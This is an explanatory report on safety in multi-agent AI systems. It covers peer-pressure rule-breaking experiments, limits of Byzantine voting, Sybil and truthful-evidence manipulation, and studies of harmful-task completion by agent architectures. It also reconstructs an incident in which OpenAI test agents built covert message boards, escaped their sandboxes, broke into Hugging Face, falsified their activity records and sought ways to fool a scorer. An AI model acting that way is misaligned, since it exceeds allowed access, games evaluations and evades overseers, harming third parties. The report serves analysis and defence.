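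How far an outbreak would spread is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues put their measured success rates into a version of the infection model with 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle and that owners clean up 5% of infections in that time. Under these assumptions, the infection settles at 95 to 97% of the agents. If owners clean up half of infections per cycle, it settles at 37 to 58%, and it dies out if each agent also meets only one other per cycle. The result depends heavily on how often agents meet, which they assumed rather than measured. They also acknowledge that real chats contain other traffic and people who might notice an odd request, so a real outbreak would probably spread more slowly than in their tests.

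### Rule-breaking learned from peers

The second kind of spread needs no hidden instruction. In 2026 the security company Check Point tested whether an agent would break a rule after seeing its teammates do so. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by the company's research engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent that had to write a report for a finance team using a file from a folder its instructions told it not to open. To follow the rule, the agent had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the updates in advance.

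| What the agent saw on the board | Opened the folder | Comparison runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates insisting that the restriction had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| An argument that a brief look would cost less than three blocked tasks | 9% | 33% |
| A request to return an earlier favour | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate that accepted the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates that accepted the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
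| Eight teammates that accepted the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

Arguing with the agent made it more likely to keep the rule, which it called "categorical" in one reply. Teammates that changed their minds made it less likely to keep the rule, even though they gave no reasons and asked for nothing. Laurmaa suggests that a teammate's reversal looks to an agent like a sign of new information, while an argument is easier to recognise as pressure.

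In some of the runs where the agent broke the rule, it referred to an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. After seeing eight teammates open the folder, the agent might reasonably have concluded that the message was true. That would make its behaviour less like human conformity than it first appears. Repeating the test with a notice from the manager that the rule still applied would help to separate the two explanations. If the agent still followed its teammates, it would be copying them rather than drawing a mistaken conclusion about the rule.

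In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate, and in about 90% of them it gave no reason. Only the comparison between runs revealed its teammates' influence. Someone reading just that agent's log would find an unexplained violation, so investigators also need a record of the messages it had seen beforehand. Agents sometimes do mention their peers. In the Hugging Face case, one of OpenAI's agents wrote that its peers were "doing it".

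Check Point sells security products for agents, and its experiment covers one unnamed model in one scenario. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time on its own. This makes any influence easy to measure, but the results are weak evidence about rules that agents almost always keep. Because the teammates followed a script, the experiment shows how one agent responds to a group, but not how a habit spreads from agent to agent. In a follow-up that partly addresses this, messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones.

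An attacker could exploit the same tendency by posting a few fake changes of mind on a shared board. The posts wouldn't need to contain instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss them.

Peer influence also changes the infection model, because agents can start breaking a rule without having met a rule-breaker. In Check Point's main series, 44% did so with no reversals to copy. The simplest way to include this is to add a term *a*(1 − *p*) to the equation, where *a* is the rate at which compliant agents start breaking the rule unprompted. This removes the threshold. With *b* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.15, a self-copying message dies out. But if just 1% of compliant agents per round start breaking the rule unprompted, rule-breaking settles at about 14% of the group, compared with 6% if agents didn't influence each other. Cutting off the first offender doesn't end such an outbreak,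 because other agents keep restarting it. Giving the agents a permitted way to get the file would lower *a* for all of them.

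## How many faulty agents can a group tolerate when it decides together?

A company that doesn't trust any single agent can ask several and follow the majority. Suppose seven of the manufacturer's agents have to vote before it changes a supplier's bank details. A result that computer scientists had worked out by 1982 shows that such a group can tolerate at most two liars. This result protects language-model agents less than it seems to, because one hostile web page can mislead several of them at once.

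### The Byzantine generals

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. They must agree whether to attack, but some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. When one general sends the others an order, all the loyal recipients must follow the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order he sent. If each general shares his opinion using a method that guarantees this, the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions and can decide by majority.

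Three members can't reliably agree if one of them may be lying. Suppose agent A tells B that the supplier's new account is genuine, and C tells B that A called it fake. B can't tell whether C is lying about A or A told them different things. B has to follow A, because A may be honest, and C has to follow A for the same reason. So if A is the liar and told C that the account was fake, B and C reach opposite conclusions.

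A fourth agent solves the problem. A sends its vote to B, C and D, they tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If D lies, B and C still have two true reports against one false one. If A lies, the other three compare the same reports, so they reach the same conclusion.

In general, *n* members can tolerate *f* liars only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so tolerating two liars takes seven members and tolerating three takes ten. If six members could tolerate two liars, three agents could tolerate one by each playing the part of two members, but three agents can't tolerate a liar. Tolerating liars also takes more messages. Seven agents need 42 messages to send each other their votes once, but 1,092 to share them by Lamport and colleagues' method when up to two agents may be liars.

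These figures assume that every member can message every other. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a later result for networks with missing links, which must also stay connected after losing any 2*f* members to guarantee agreement. Removing the hub of a star network disconnects its workers, so a star can't guarantee agreement with even one lying member, however many workers it has. A lying hub, for example, could give each worker a different account of how the others voted. Workers in a centralised design may not need to agree, because the orchestrator can decide for them, but the decision then depends entirely on the orchestrator.

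A group needs fewer honest members if every message carries a signature that nobody can forge. B and C can then tell that A lied by comparing the two contradictory messages it signed. This lets the honest members agree on a list of votes, however many members lie. But the majority vote is reliable only if honest members outnumber liars. If four of seven agents lie, the three honest agents will see the same list, but four of its votes will be false.

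Agreement also doesn't make a decision correct. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system with a faulty input device, such as a radar. Their method can ensure only that all the computers use the same reading. Similarly, seven honest agents that read the same hostile page can agree to pay the thief.

### Agents that fail together

The Byzantine bound doesn't say how likely it is that more than *f* members will fail. If five agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are wrong is

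10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

If all five agents share one weakness and always fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so five agents are no more reliable than one. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding agents can't bring that below 5%, because the shared cause affects the added agents too.

If five of the seven agents run the same model and read the same supplier page, one successful injection on that page can give an attacker all five votes. The group would then have five faulty members, when it can tolerate only two.

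A common way to measure the loss is the effective number of voters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *ρ* is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if voters always fail together. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

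*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measures these correlations in models that judge which of two answers is better. It compares the models' verdicts with reference labels from two collections, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF. The correlations and effective numbers below are for RewardBench.

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct, RewardBench | Majority correct, PKU-SafeRLHF |
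|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet on RewardBench they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was still the most accurate there, because each model alone was right more than 90% of the time. The effective number measures how much separate evidence a vote contains, but it can't predict how often the majority will be right.

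Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

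A majority vote can be less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Part of the gap may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones, but the models' errors were also correlated. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

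The models made all of these mistakes without an attacker involved. An attacker can search for text that misleads every model in the group, so correlations measured on ordinary questions may understate the danger.

### Members without a limit

The bound also depends on a fixed list of members. Suppose the manufacturer relies on supplier ratings that any buyer's agent can post on an online marketplace, and 20 honest agents have rated a filter company. The group can tolerate up to nine liars alongside them under the 3*f* + 1 rule. A fraudster can break the guarantee by registering ten accounts, and gain a simple majority by registering 21. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If accounts are free, the fraudster can keep adding them until the faulty share is close to 100%.

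Signatures don't prevent fake members from voting, because each one can sign with a valid key of its own. A closed system has the same weakness if its agents can copy themselves and every copy gets a vote. A hijacked agent can then outvote the others without hijacking any of them. The company could make all copies share one vote, but it would need software outside the agents to record which agent started which.

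### When language models try to agree

The bound guarantees that a reliable procedure exists, but agents that are only told to reach agreement may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) found this in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, which tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds. To succeed, they had to settle on one of the starting numbers and vote to stop. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

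Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded even when no member was faulty. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model and 15.8% with the smaller one. The larger model's rate was 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention that some members might be malicious and 59.1% when they did, so a security warning can itself make a group less likely to succeed.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones. The success rate fell further, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely settled on an invalid number. In a vote on bank details, running out of time would delay a genuine change but wouldn't send money to a thief. The experiment also made agreement easier for the honest agents by requiring each faulty agent to send everyone the same message. The generals' problem is hard because traitors can send different messages to different generals.

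Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. Adding two attackers made a group of 17, which could in theory have tolerated up to five. The group reached agreement in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings, with ten runs for each.

Agreement rose to about 100% when ordinary software discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, removing as many from each end as there were attackers. Agreement stayed at that level when the software allowed for six attackers but there were four or fewer, so a company would need to know only an upper limit on the number of attackers, not the exact number.

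The filter worked so well partly because the attackers didn't know about it and had instructions to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range could evade it. The method also requires values with a meaningful middle. It could help agents agree on a price for 200 filters, but not on a bank account number, because a false one isn't too high or too low.

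For a yes-or-no vote, the company can avoid much of this trouble by having a program collect and count the votes. It then has to protect the program, and the votes may still be wrong.

### Liars, colluders and selective truth

A few liars can cause a wrong decision without forming a majority, because honest agents sometimes vote for the wrong answer too. If one of the five independent voters from the earlier example always votes for the wrong answer, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 0.9% to 5.2%. With two liars it is 27%, because a mistake by any one of the three honest agents is then enough.

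Averaging scores can give a single faulty evaluator even more influence. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which faulty evaluators gave full marks to other faulty agents' answers and zero to honest ones. Suppose four honest evaluators give a good quotation 80 points and a bad one 60, while a faulty fifth gives the good one 0 and the bad one 100. The bad quotation has the higher average, 68 to 64, but the good one has the higher median (the middle score), 80 to 60.

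In a debate, a liar can also change how honest members vote. In a 2025 experiment by Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, cited by Berdoz and colleagues, one deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models' answers. The Byzantine bound offers little help here because it assumes that honest members follow their procedure, and a language model may abandon its procedure when given a persuasive argument.

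The bound already allows for liars who coordinate, so collusion doesn't weaken it, but collusion does make the number of liars harder to estimate. Schroeder de Witt points to work from 2024 in which agents hid messages to each other in harmless-looking text, a technique called steganography. Yang and colleagues conclude that reading agents' messages can't establish that their votes are independent. These older demonstrations show that hidden channels are possible but are weak evidence of how often agents would use them in practice.

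An attacker can also mislead a group using only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, a team of attacking agents selected true fragments from social media and arranged them to suggest the rumour without stating it. The earlier paper *Lying with Truths* introduced this method. In that paper, the attackers spread the fragments across fake accounts so that they looked like independent reports.

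One rumour held that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. Posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death. An agent that read them concluded he had died first, although none of them gave the order of the deaths.

Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Hu, He and colleagues also had five analysts read the same posts and vote. The majority accepted 59.6 to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. The five analysts were runs of the same model reading the same feed, so they were likely to make the same errors.

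These figures show how often agents accepted claims that no single post established, but the claims weren't necessarily false, since some rumours turn out to be true. Some of the posts also came close to stating the claim. For a rumour that a suspect had converted to Islam, the attackers' material mentioned reports of a conversion. Even so, the result shows that any defence that checks statements one at a time can miss this kind of attack. A thief could truthfully tell the purchasing agents that a supplier has moved offices and that its old bank branch has closed, and let them infer that the new account is genuine.

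### What the remedies assume

Using different models helps only if they fail on different inputs. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models shared few errors with small open ones, so mixing them added separate evidence. But the mixed group had the most accurate majority on only one of the two datasets. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes one vote per model family, so that five versions of one model can't outvote two others. This assumes that models from the same family share more errors than models from different families, which Hossain and colleagues found on one dataset but not on another. Giving copies of one model different instructions is cheaper, but *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that it didn't solve the problem of shared errors in competition mathematics.

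Having agents and employees check separate evidence deals more directly with the poisoned page. One agent could examine the supplier's email while another checks past invoices, and an employee could ring the phone number already on file. This assumes that an attacker has reached no more than one of these sources. If the attacker has also copied the false account into the supplier file, an agent that consults the file provides no independent evidence.

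Hu, He and colleagues tested a monitor that warns agents when no single post would establish a claim. It improved the agents' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. But it found a supporting post for only 39% of the non-rumour claims used for comparison. The monitor doesn't combine posts, so a sound conclusion that depends on two posts can look unsupported.

A company could also give more weight to agents with a good record. It would need trusted answers to score them against, and would have to assume that past behaviour predicts the next vote. An attacker can exploit that assumption by voting honestly on small purchases and then dishonestly on a large one. Hossain and colleagues used a small set of trusted answers to choose between voting rules, and their method selected a plain majority on each of eight factuality datasets.

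*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents, with votes weighted by confidence, reached the right answer every time even with six faulty members, far beyond the classical bound. But each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models could answer them and weak ones couldn't, and the faulty members seem to have been weak models rather than skilled liars. The method behind the perfect scores reads confidence from a model's internal activity, which an outside attacker would have no reason to expose. When agents stated their own confidence, the groups got only 20 to 40% of the safety questions right.

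Signed identities show who cast each vote and expose members who contradict themselves. They can limit Sybil attacks only if the issuer can stop one party from collecting many identities, which is especially hard when the agents belong to different organisations. They also don't show whether an agent still serves the company that registered it, because a hijacked agent signs the hijacker's vote with its own valid key.

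## What happened when OpenAI's isolated agents joined forces against Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in which OpenAI meant each to work alone. The agents had found a place to leave each other messages, and within a day some were assigning work to others.

Three first-hand accounts cover the case. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI published a technical report in August. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

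### Separate agents on a shared registry

The test, called ExploitGym, is a capture-the-flag exercise in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these attempts in parallel. Each agent had one task and its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others.

The agents needed to install software packages, which OpenAI supplied from an internal registry running on Artifactory. The registry didn't isolate its users from each other, so an agent could see which packages other agents were fetching. It could also create a folder whose name was a message. Creating a folder took only the permissions needed to install packages, so a list of each agent's permissions would have looked harmless.

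Any agent that found the folders could read what the others had written. The 1,200 agents were designed to have no links to each other, but up to 719,400 pairs could now exchange messages. Nearly all the messages went through the registry, which stored them but assigned no work. The agents therefore formed a distributed system in the sense used here, although OpenAI could have watched or cut most of the traffic at the registry.

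### The message boards of May and June

The first such message OpenAI has found dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the registry asking for the file. The next day other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the registry to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

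People at OpenAI saw parts of this at the time. Around 26 May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the registry. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the registry as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

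On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the registry down. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the route to administrator access and started a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or recognise how much the communication between agents mattered.

Tests resumed on 7 July. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' transcripts started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt registry to 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later. Agents still tended to write messages after the old ones had been erased. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier boards were in use, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication.

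### From a request for help to a break-in

The main board began late on 8 July. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, had concluded that the task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours of that message, 53 agents had made 1,188 posts. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off.

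Many of the tasks really were impossible, because the agent could not break in through the weakness it had to use. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers without breaking into anything. They held back from submitting them because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found its answer another way.

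As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on 9 July and received full marks, but they spent the following days looking for a way past the nonexistent check.

The agents' reasoning shows that they hoped Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, would have records of other test runs with clues to how the scorer worked. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials online on 10 July, and the break-in began early the next morning. Agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers, take private data and code, and gain administrator access to parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents also falsified small parts of their own activity records while testing ways to fool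 the scorer.

A large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not that they had gone rogue. Its disclosure assumed that an attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. Commercial models refused to process logs full of malicious code, so Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model, instead.

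On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this happened when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### Where the accounts differ

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
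| Dates | Break-in from 11 to 13 July | Same, with a peak on 11 July | Recorded actions from 9 to 13 July |
| Size | Commands run on 41 data-processing workers | About 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 in the attack | More than 17,000 recorded actions |
| Working credentials found on 10 July | 14 | 2 | Not given |
| Main motive | Finding solutions to the tasks | Learning how the scorer worked | Not given |
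| Tasks without a solution | 22% never solved | 30 to 40% impossible, by the estimate of ExploitGym's creators | Not given |

Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), counts about 17,600 actions starting on 9 July, but the first of its two stages took place on other organisations' systems. Hugging Face says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure, which fits OpenAI's dates. The difference over credentials remains unexplained, but OpenAI's figure is probably the better one because OpenAI has the complete records.

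The disagreement about motive is partly about emphasis. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most had both motives. When the AI systems had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. Either way, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task as OpenAI intended.

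The figures for unsolvable tasks measure different things. A task can be impossible as designed and still count as solved, because an agent can sometimes reach a correct answer by a route that the test doesn't allow. According to OpenAI's own figures, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

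### A hub that nobody designed

About ten hours after the main board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the work. PHASEONE[big] divided the search for a way past the scorer into several projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments.

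While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Its work also spread indirectly, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

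PHASEONE[big] had become a partial hub in a distributed group. It split up work and handed it out, as the orchestrator in the purchasing system does. But it had no special permissions and didn't control which messages the others saw, and about nine in ten assignments came from others.

Coordination also shifted away from PHASEONE[big], which sent some assignments related to Hugging Face but didn't lead the attack. JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, became one of the main coordinators and sorted agents into different lines of work. Cutting off PHASEONE[big] on 10 July would therefore probably not have prevented the break-in. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. So many other agents stopped at the same time that nobody can say how much losing the coordinators contributed to the drop.

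The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When a shared file disappeared and its owner then went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for a veto and then restored the file from a copy. The rules worked less well when another agent proposed something risky and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages. At least one agent seems to have followed a signed order without checking the signature.

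By working together, the agents learned things none could have learned alone. The scorer ran only after an agent finished, so no agent could observe its own scoring. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs ended. Others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, often after a recruiter had pressed them.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to accounts in which agents "sacrificed themselves" and would prefer the dry style of an accident report. The transcripts partly support his objection. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent that still expected to pass cancelled its experiment because continuing was too risky for its own result. The group had found no general way past the scorer by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues can't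 tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Why so many agents joined

More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. That rate covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed on it, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the high rate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and found none that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of it. One agent acknowledged the limit and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The classifier found that 25 of the 100 agents from the busiest hour had a direct assignment, and that 21 mentioned helping their peers. Peer influence may have been stronger than those mentions suggest, because the agents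 in Check Point's experiment copied rule-breaking teammates without mentioning them.

The agents occasionally held back. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board, rather than anyone at OpenAI, whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a fellow attacker vetoed it as social engineering. Across all the transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

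OpenAI traces the behaviour to four patterns of misalignment that it also found in training. One is reward hacking. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found agents using tools that nobody had meant them to use. One had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set it, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the record. Such attempts became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

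The other two patterns are persistence and unauthorised communication. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an approved tool, and believes they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

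These patterns fit together because an agent with an impossible task keeps trying, probes the registry, and finds other agents there with the same problem. But OpenAI has reported trends but no experiments. To show that training in collaboration produced the message boards, it would have to train a similar model without collaboration and see whether the boards still appeared.

### How the investigators read the transcripts

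Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to read them and pick out passages for checking. The model made errors that the investigators were slow to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages on the board are more reliable than the percentages for motives because they come largely from searches for fixed patterns in the records.

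OpenAI set the dates and agreed the questions in advance. The questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well the company had responded. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment beyond computing credits, and used about $400,000 worth. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly out of concern that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders.

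Because OpenAI locked the research model away after the incident, nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the test with, say, only solvable tasks. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence, never planned to release it, and tested it without the safeguards in its products, so the case is weak evidence of how often customers' agents would behave this way. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which shows that the behaviour wasn't confined to one experimental model.

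### Does "rogue" fit?

Under the definition used here, the agents went rogue. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, many of them recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, and no outsider was steering them. The assignments posted on the board complicate this a little, because an agent that obeys a stranger's message behaves much like a hijacked one. But the assignments came from OpenAI's own agents, so the aim came from inside the system.

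Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks but very rarely about deceiving people, although some gave malicious uploads to Hugging Face innocent-sounding descriptions. That pattern fits cheating on a task better than pursuing a hidden goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise describes the case as a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task by unintended means.

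OpenAI treats the incident as a failure of both alignment and security. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it needed stronger controls and could have responded earlier. Critics put more of the blame on the company and its systems. Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. According to *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026), fifteen attorneys general wrote that the incident showed OpenAI was unable or unwilling to ensure its products were safe. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little reason to adopt safety controls on their own.

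Considerable evidence supports the critics. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared registry and impossible tasks, and its staff saw the message boards weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In follow-up tests, giving agents the software and instructions from its public products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. These are the company's own early results, but they suggest the configuration affected what the agents tried to do as well as what they could reach.

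The configuration still doesn't explain why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of scope. A tendency that one set of instructions suppresses can also return under another, and OpenAI's customers write their own instructions. Repairing the infrastructure alone had failed once, when agents built a new board within a day of restarting on the rebuilt registry. Retraining or withdrawing one model would not have been enough either, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the registry and used it to regain administrator access.

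## Do experiments show that centralised or distributed designs are safer?

Controlled tests haven't shown either centralised or distributed designs to be safer overall. In one study, a centralised "star" design completed more harmful browser tasks than a chain or a mesh, but fewer harmful coding tasks than either. Results vary like this partly because "safer" covers several abilities, such as refusing a malicious request or recovering from a faulty agent's mistakes, and a design can help with one and hurt another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a distributed group, but nobody has run the same agents under one orchestrator, so we can't tell from the incident whether the design made the damage worse.

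### When the user asks for harm

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs in three settings. A malicious user asked for 100 harmful browser tasks (such as sending a phishing email), 160 pieces of malicious code, and 44 harmful desktop tasks (such as preparing letters to a list of blackmail victims). The table shows how often agents running on GPT-4o completed the harmful task.

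| Setting | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (100 tasks) | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Code (160 tasks) | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop (44 tasks) | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Each team had four specialists. In the browser, for example, there was one agent each for clicking, filling in forms, scrolling and opening pages.

The star did worst in the browser and the chain did worst at coding, both by margins too large to put down to chance. The other results are less certain. The star completed 28 of the 160 coding tasks and the mesh completed 33, which is close to a tie, and the desktop percentages represent two, four, seven and six tasks. Language models graded the runs, and when the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the logs they hadn't already reviewed, they found errors in 7% of those they checked. They corrected these errors, but the unchecked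 logs probably contain more.

### Who sees the whole task

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much of the request each agent can see. In one browser task, the user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to get confidential project details from a manager. The single agent saw the whole request and refused. In the star, the orchestrator told the form-filling agent to enter an address, then a subject, then the message, and told the clicking agent to press "Send". Each specialist started with an empty context and saw only its own instruction, so none had much reason to object.

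Every agent in the mesh could see the goal and refuse, which may be why the mesh completed so few harmful browser tasks. The coding chain passed work from a designer to a programmer, then to a reviewer and a tester. By the time a request for malware reached the programmer, it looked like an ordinary specification. The chain refused 8% of requests at the planning stage, compared with 84% for the single agent.

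This explanation accounts for the specialists' behaviour better than the orchestrator's. The orchestrator in the browser star saw the full request, yet it refused at the planning stage only 45% of the time, compared with 75% for the single agent. Orchestrators with one general-purpose worker refused 82 to 94% of the time, so having a subordinate wasn't enough to lower the refusal rate. Something about dividing the work among specialists made GPT-4o less likely to refuse, but the experiment doesn't show what. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, so telling the orchestrator to assess the whole request first might have changed the result.

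The tests of different roles also show how little the word "star" predicts. All the designs in the next table are stars.

| Agents under the orchestrator | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker (three ways of handing over the work) | 3–5% | 14.4–25.0% | 2.3–4.5% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

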